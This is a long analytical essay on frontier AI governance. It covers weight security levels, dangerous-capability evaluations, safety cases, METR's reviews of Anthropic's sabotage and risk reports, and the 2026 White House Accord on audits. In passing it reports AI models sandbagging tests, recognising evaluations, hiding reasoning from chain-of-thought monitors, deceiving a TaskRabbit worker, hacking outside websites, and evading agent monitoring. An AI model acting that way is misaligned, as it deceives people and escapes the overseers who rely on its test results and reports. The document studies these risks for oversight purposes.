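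RAND's experts would probably share his worry that the focus on weights drew effort away from ordinary security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attack. They overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure is important. RAND also advised companies to get each level working before spending heavily on the next.

RAND thanked Karnofsky for helping with its report, including its strategic thinking, so he contributed to both the research and the policy. But he is criticising an emphasis that he promoted and takes responsibility for, which makes his criticism more credible than praise from him would be.

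RAND's report also helps explain the confusion over insiders that he described. RAND made protection against insiders a key goal of SL3, and Anthropic's policy listed "internal employees" among possible thieves. The same version of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, but staff who read either document could reasonably have concluded that the standard covered a skilled engineer with authorised access.

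Google DeepMind has also stopped short of SL3 for misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes its "Security Level 2+" as a higher standard than before. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For weapons, DeepMind argues that the people a dangerous model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that states might want the model but thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. These are reasonable arguments about particular dangers, though a thief could also sell or publish the weights. Both companies have settled between two of RAND's levels, at the point where protection against their own staff becomes expensive.

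Outsiders can use RAND's scale to ask precisely how secure a developer is today, but the scale gives them no way to check the answer, and they mostly have to take the developer's word for it. xAI claims that its security is already sufficient against motivated non-state thieves. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for independent testing, with the results going to its management.

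### Targets out of reach

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The most capable states can stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about and combine hacking with spies and physical access. Some of the necessary defences did not yet exist, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to put them all in place. RAND said only that a system meeting every requirement "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks by these states.

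No company in METR's survey targets SL5. The top of DeepMind's scale in 2024 was roughly equivalent to SL5, but DeepMind had not yet assigned security levels to its capability thresholds. DeepMind now recommends at most SL4, which it reserves for models that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, and it adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Meta promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Microsoft acknowledges that security for such models needs further work. This fits Stelling and colleagues' finding that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards in general without specifying them in advance.

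OpenAI put off the problem in 2025, writing that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. In September 2026 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached that threshold, but it had apparently not published the update by early December.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about the gap. In July 2026 it recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For the research threshold, its plan includes "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April. GovAI points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections when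 it turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry.

RAND's finding about SL5 does not by itself justify this retreat, because RAND never called SL4 impossible. Karnofsky argued instead that Anthropic could not build such security in time without nearly halting development. When Anthropic tried to prepare for its next standard, it lost the urgency of the ASL-3 effort. Its choice seemed to be either to pursue long shots that would probably waste resources or to make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

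Anthropic and DeepMind both argue that one company's security achieves little if its rivals' models are easier to steal. This is true when several companies have equally dangerous models, since a thief needs only one. The argument is much less convincing for the leading company, whose model is the one most worth stealing. Waiting for the rest of the industry also wastes time, because some security measures take years to build. RAND advised companies that expected to need a high security level soon to start the slowest work early.

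RAND's scale has at least made it easy to see that Anthropic lowered its security goals. If Anthropic had promised only "state-of-the-art" security, it could have lowered them without changing the wording of its promise.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Even perfect protection for weights would not stop a rival from stealing the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of such improvements. A rival who learned the latest techniques could therefore save years of work.

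These secrets are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain them. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people know all of an important technique. At the two highest levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would be hard to reconcile with how AI companies work and might require government help. A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas.

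RAND published the new report on 20 July 2026, after Anthropic and DeepMind released their latest frameworks. If later versions of those frameworks include the report's levels for protecting ideas, it will at least be clear that the report came first.

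## Capability evaluations, safety cases and outside review of companies' risk claims

Outsiders can test a developer's models, but they cannot check its security without access to its networks and buildings. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for autonomous replication before their wider release. While testing GPT-4, ARC had it write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions the episode as a reminder that testing for a dangerous ability can itself do harm.

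"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) made tests for dangerous capabilities the basis of a general plan for deciding when to train and release models. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at frontier developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from GovAI, ARC, universities and other institutes. DeepMind's 2024 framework called for tests at regular intervals, an idea that its own staff had helped to publish, so the paper is poor evidence of what outside research contributed on its own.

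### What an evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Alignment is harder to test, because a model may behave well in a test and badly when it has a real chance to gain influence. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own.

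Evaluation results are supposed to guide both training and release. If earlier or smaller models give worrying results, the developer should delay a training run or train a weaker model. Before release, it should use the results to decide whether to release the model at all and with which safeguards. If it does release the model, it should widen access in stages as evidence of safety builds up.

In practice, applying capability thresholds depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, while other participants had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, and participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was 2.8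 times. But the Opus 4 score had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been from 2 to 3, even ignoring uncertainty about the control group. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, but not to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 42%.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Elizabeth Barnes of METR described a newer problem in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. OpenAI's o1 model reasoned at length before answering, but OpenAI hid that reasoning. If a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly, an evaluator who saw only its answers could not distinguish it from a weak model. Barnes did not think this was very likely to be happening, but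 evaluators who cannot detect it would miss the most dangerous case.

Barnes also thinks developers test too late. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent heavily on it, staff want to use it, and thieves may be able to steal it. She would rather developers check, before a large training run, how close their existing models are to a threshold and whether the next safeguards will be ready in time. She even suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release, because outside experts can examine a public model and warn people about it, but can't examine a more dangerous one that a company uses in secret.

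### Safety cases

Even a reliable evaluation score doesn't show that a release is safe. That also requires a safety case, which is an argument for why a model that fails certain capability tests could not cause a catastrophe in use.

Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that their designs followed set rules, which gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. With a safety case, reviewers assume a system is unsafe until its developer convinces them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024), the GovAI paper that recommended the format to developers, says that a collection of test results or a checklist of good practices is not enough.

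Seven months earlier, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had worked out in *Safety Cases* how to apply the method to advanced AI. They describe four kinds of argument, which they expect developers to need in turn as models improve. At first, a developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer must argue that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent one, and later that the model will behave well even though it could do great damage. Eventually, the argument may have to rest on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

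The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, took up the same idea. AISI reasoned that capability tests were enough for existing models, which could not cause an irreversible loss of human control, but that much more capable ones would require other evidence. It also produced a safety case template for current systems, which it called a proof of concept because a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as the developer's safety culture. Marie Buhl, the lead author of GovAI's paper, later wrote about safety cases for AISI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents them as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks.

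### One argument from top to bottom

GovAI's paper sketches a safety case for a model that anyone can use online. The developer first defines unacceptable risk, here as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer's main claim is that the model's risk is below this level because the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. To support this, the developer consults experts to draw up a list of red lines, which are abilities a model would need to be dangerous, and argues that the model has none of them.

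Clymer and colleagues set out what the developer must show at the next level down. Suppose one red line is the ability to shut down a regional power grid. The developer would have to defend six claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, has identified ways that someone could use the model to shut down the grid.
2. The team has designed simpler tasks, such as breaking into a mock control system, that any model capable of the real attack could do.
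3. The model fails these tasks even after further training on examples of people doing them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the period of use, despite updates and new tools.
6. The red team is good enough at finding methods of attack compared with the people who might really try.

The evidence supporting the safety case includes the test results, a description of how the testers obtained them, reports from outside red teams and a forecast of how much new tools might improve the model. GovAI's sketch allows for a year of such improvements, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

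The last claim is the hardest to defend, because a small team is unlikely to think of everything that millions of users might try. Even if a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six claims, they should be only about 74% sure that all six are true, assuming the doubts are independent. If any claim were false, the argument would no longer rule out a catastrophe, though that would not mean one was coming. But 74% is far short of the confidence needed to put a risk below one in ten million, and no practical set of tests could measure so small a probability directly.

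GovAI does not claim that its sketch would be good enough for a real model. It also reports the old criticism that safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate about applying safety cases to frontier AI as "nascent".

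### Safety cases in company documents

In February 2025 Google DeepMind added safety cases to its framework. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must write an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must review and approve the argument before the model's general release. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could do advanced AI research, which partly addresses Barnes's worry about models the public never sees.

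Researchers proposed safety cases for advanced AI before DeepMind required them, but it isn't clear which researchers, if any, influenced the company. GovAI's paper cites DeepMind and Anthropic among those already interested in safety cases in 2024. In GovAI's proposal, the developer writes the case, an independent third party typically reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. DeepMind adopted the written case and the decision step but did not require an outside reviewer. A year later, the reviewer of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still found limited external accountability.

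Anthropic tried out a longer kind of report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that its deployed models would act against people's interests on their own initiative, as practice for duties that might later apply under the company's policy. Version 3.0 of that policy made risk reports a regular requirement in February 2026.

A risk report contains many of the same arguments as a safety case, but it doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe enough. In its February report, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The report also considers the models' abilities together with security and other safeguards, unlike the documents Anthropic publishes with each release.

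Anthropic also had a practical reason to change, because its tests had stopped separating safe models from dangerous ones. It had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's work, but it had to rely on other evidence. A risk report leaves room for this kind of judgement, so it is important that someone outside the company examines the reasoning.

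### METR's review of the 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk on 28 October 2025, together with a review by its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, such as secretly spoiling safety research or planting flaws in code to help a later model. Its three main reasons were that the models were unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

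METR had about two months for its review and unusually good access. It read the full text, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about a capability threshold. It could question staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's own tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

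METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its reasons. Anthropic relied on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. METR pointed out that a model might learn to act on bad motives without writing them down, especially if training had punished it for suspicious-looking reasoning. It might also learn to recognise tests without any visible reasoning, and behave well only during them.

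The clearest change METR's work produced was in Anthropic's report. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without METR's question, Anthropic would probably have published a more reassuring claim than its own records supported.

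Other changes were smaller. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the report in response to the reviews. At METR's suggestion, it described some of the information it removed from the public version. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. The drop only roughly measures what Anthropic fixed, since some of the final issues were new.

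### The section METR found inadequate

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's assessments in spring 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report. It found the evidence inadequate to establish Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

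Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

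Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed out that an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

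METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt the staff survey. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt pressure to lower their estimates. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but had only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher safety level in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

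The argument itself also had gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for all other fields without explaining why dangerous automation would happen in AI research first. It also considered only full automation, though progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. The March review also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it could not have justified the model's release, and it would come too late if a future model were dangerous.

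### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the February report, neither of which would make the survey better evidence. One would clarify that a participant had not directly answered the main question, and the other would add "modest" to the description of the software improvements.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, fills more of the gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic now assesses whether AI is speeding up its research as well as whether AI could replace its researchers. It also looks at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology and energy. A new test measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score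 about 85%.

METR may have prompted some of this, but Anthropic had another reason to measure acceleration, since its policy already set a threshold for models that could double the pace of AI progress. Some of the new evidence is also weak, such as the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10%, which comes from one interview. The chain-of-thought problem from 2025 also remains, because the August report includes a section on training that exposed models' reasoning to grading.

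### Time, access and secrecy

METR's second 2026 review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had moved on to a more capable model and had published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on that model a month earlier. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that rules could set a minimum period for testing before release, including the time given to outsiders. Without such a minimum, a developer can choose between a hurried review and a thorough review of a model it has already replaced.

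Short testing periods also affect the companies' own evidence. Deloitte's specialists spent three days probing Opus 4 for help with biological weapons, and the February report applied their findings to Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had not repeated the exercise. Some staff in the survey had used unfinished versions of the model.

Companies also decide what reviewers can see and publish. In 2025, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, to check that the answers were accurate. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one person before publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, but METR could not publish the answers themselves. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

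In 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's entire review of the February report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which was a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

METR obtained better terms for a larger project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies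 had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) later reported that one of its researchers had also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and had found weaknesses that no outsider could have discovered through the public product.

### Do the published tests support the claims?

Like METR, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's conclusions go further than its evidence. He welcomed the August report for its candour, but reading it made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. For example, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a model that misbehaved persistently. Mowshowitz pointed out that its models had internet access by accident in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI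 prompted it to check.

A developer can also keep its claim true by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons originally covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more accurately, but a reader told only that the models remained below the threshold would not know that they might have crossed the old one.

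In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Mowshowitz thought "medium" might be more accurate, but Anthropic had no written definitions of these terms that could settle the disagreement.

### How close are the evaluators?

METR can see this much because Anthropic trusts it, which raises the objection that evaluators are too close to the companies they assess. Holden Karnofsky, one of the four people who wrote Anthropic's pilot report, had worked with METR on responsible scaling policies in 2023. A few METR staff commented informally on drafts of the pilot before METR's official review began. METR also depends on companies for future access, so it has a reason to avoid angering them.

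METR replies that its agreements protect companies' secrets without restricting its judgement. It considered Anthropic's right to check the 2025 review reasonable because METR had seen sensitive material, and it reported that the check did not change its conclusions or tone. It also describes its access, and the limits on that access, in detail. In 2026 it published two versions of each review, one assessing the original report and one allowing for expected corrections. It told readers to rely on the first, so a company can't remove METR's criticism by fixing the mistake.

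The May review is the best evidence for METR's independence. METR said publicly that Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion, when Anthropic could still have blocked publication. Subtler effects, such as on which questions METR chooses to ask, are harder to rule out. Barnes said in her interview that she was anxious not to penalise companies for being more open. That is reasonable, because developers will disclose less if they are criticised whenever they disclose something. But the same concern may also make an evaluator gentler with a company that cooperates.

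METR extended its work in 2026 to investigating incidents in which AI agents had acted against people's wishes.

A reviewer's closeness to a developer would matter less if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews, but it had not requested one of the August report when Anthropic published it. METR's expertise is also limited. It did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said that it lacked the knowledge to judge how quickly AI might automate research in such fields. A review of a single report also doesn't cover everything else a developer does, and AVERI wants auditors to examine whole companies instead.

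## Independent audits and the White House Accord of September 2026

METR's reviews each test the argument in a single report. Other researchers have asked who should check the company that writes the reports. They borrow many of their answers from banks and other large corporations, which have long divided this work among managers, internal auditors and outside auditors.

### Audit inside and outside the company

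In 2022 Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, suggested that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence", a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who build and run the product and deal with its risks day to day. The second is a group of risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those staff. The third is internal audit, a team that answers to the board rather than senior management and checks whether the other two lines are working. Schuett argued that this would expose risks that nobody had taken responsibility for and help the board oversee managers.

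A year later he argued for internal audit specifically. An internal audit team could find safeguards that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of the risk the company is taking, and hear from employees who want to report a problem. He did not think internal audit would be enough by itself. Judging by SaferAI's grades, most developers have not publicly committed even to that.

Outsiders have little reason to trust a company's account of its own audits. In 2025 Aidan Homewood, Noemi Dreksler and others at GovAI and elsewhere therefore examined third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They suggested a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical choice, such as who does the review, what the reviewer can see and what the company publishes afterwards. Such reviews are limited,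 because a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors go beyond verifying a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The 48 authors include staff of AVERI, GovAI, METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. None lists a frontier developer as an employer, though Brundage and several others used to work at OpenAI.

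They want audits to cover the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. The model may be safe while the company uses a more dangerous one internally or stores model weights insecurely. An audit should examine the company's software, hardware and decision-making, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

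### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
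| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | A fuller view of risk across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and more claims checked directly | Greater confidence about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to detect deliberate concealment | Ruling out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

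Higher-level audits cost more and take longer because the auditor checks things that a lower-level audit takes on trust. In its 2025 review, for example, METR had to take most of Anthropic's answers on trust. An auditor at a higher level would try to verify them using training records, computing logs and interviews with staff.

Length of access also matters because AI systems change so often that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions fail. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

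Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by AISI and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which developers fixed before releasing their models. But nobody had yet done a full audit of the kind they describe, so its benefits are mostly inferred from other industries. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that their rivals avoid.

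### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

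1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
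4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the Accord.

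On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal audit team that can report directly to the board is designed for this situation. The second and fourth layers could therefore do some good even if the external audits prove weak, provided the internal team is independent of the executives it reports on.

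The Accord came without dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
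| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had examined anything. The first item is also looser than the Accord's second layer, because monitoring models is a different job from checking whether the monitoring works. Several signatories already had teams monitoring models.

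### The resemblance

It is tempting to conclude that the research produced the Accord. GovAI researchers had argued for internal audit and outside reviews, AVERI had argued for independent audits of whole companies, and eight months after AVERI's paper six companies promised both kinds of audit. But companies have used a similar arrangement for their accounts for decades:

| Element | Governance research | Accord | Financial accounts of a large listed US company |
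|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | First line of defence | Controls on models | Management's controls on financial reporting |
| Risk and compliance specialists | Second line of defence | No separate layer | Varies by company |
| Internal check | Third line of defence | Internal team | Internal audit |
| External check | Compliance reviews and frontier AI audits | Auditor or evaluator | External auditor |
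| Board | Receives internal auditors' reports | Independent committee | Independent audit committee |
| Statement of how much assurance an audit gives | Four assurance levels | None | Set by auditing standards |
| Oversight of auditors | A proposed non-profit body | None | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |

The Accord matches financial practice at least as well as it matches the research. It leaves out Schuett's separate second line of defense, and it has none of the features that would point specifically to AVERI's paper, such as the assurance levels or the supervision of auditors. Schuett and AVERI both drew on corporate practice, so a shared source would explain the similarity even if neither influenced the Accord.

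The third layer does take one small detail from AI, because it allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and that word suits organisations such as METR and Apollo better than accounting firms. Whoever wrote the text seems to have known how developers already have their models tested, but any of the six companies could have supplied that knowledge. The line about models hacking other systems is even easier to explain, because three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did so.

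A resemblance that could have several explanations is only weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30% chance that governance research influenced the Accord. They think a text like this one would be 90% likely with that influence and 70% likely without it, because executives already know the financial auditing model. Seeing the text should raise their estimate to only about 36%.

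### Who wrote it

No researchers appear in the known accounts of how the text was written. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported the day after the signing that the idea came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives a fuller account based on reports by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

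On the day, Zuckerberg had claimed less credit, saying that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Both versions could be true if he wrote the first draft and the others commented on it. Either way, the text took only days to write, and people drafting that quickly tend to use what they already know.

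Zuckerberg was already familiar with a very similar arrangement. Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took effect in 2020, required the company to run a privacy programme with its own compliance officers, submit to regular assessments by an independent third party, and create an independent privacy committee of its board. A Meta lawyer recently argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

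This makes the settlement a more likely model for Zuckerberg's draft than a research paper. That inference is based on the draft's similarity to the settlement and his opportunity to use it, but no public evidence shows that he did. If he did, he kept its structure without its legal force.

In August the administration was also considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Zuckerberg objected in a phone call with Trump but did not ask him to abandon the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that its appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would run either model then under consideration. Some form of self-regulation, supervised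 or not, was therefore likely with or without AVERI.

The research could still have had an indirect effect. By mid-September, auditors were becoming "a key part of plans to rein in frontier AI", as Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and AVERI had spent months promoting independent audits. An executive who had never read its paper might have picked up the idea from colleagues who had. The research could also have reached the government through Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper and had advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025. None of this shows whether anyone consulted a researcher about the Accord. The people who commented on the draft have not published their notes, and Meta declined to discuss the matter with Politico.

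The link between governance research and the Accord is therefore unproven.

### What the companies still have to decide

The Accord is short, so most of its effect will depend on how companies carry it out. Researchers have already worked on nearly all of the details it leaves out, so their best chance of influence may come after the signing.

The Accord does not define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open what independence means and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. Avani Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably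 bring it business and keep out some competitors.

Other professional auditors with similar interests have made similar arguments. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The accounting firm EY soon published advice for boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026). The auditors' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong about the gap, and AVERI, which does not sell audits, wants much the same safeguards and some stricter ones: waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

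Brundage and colleagues also propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors. It could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The administration would already be familiar with this model because Jay Clayton, who chairs its AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises that board.
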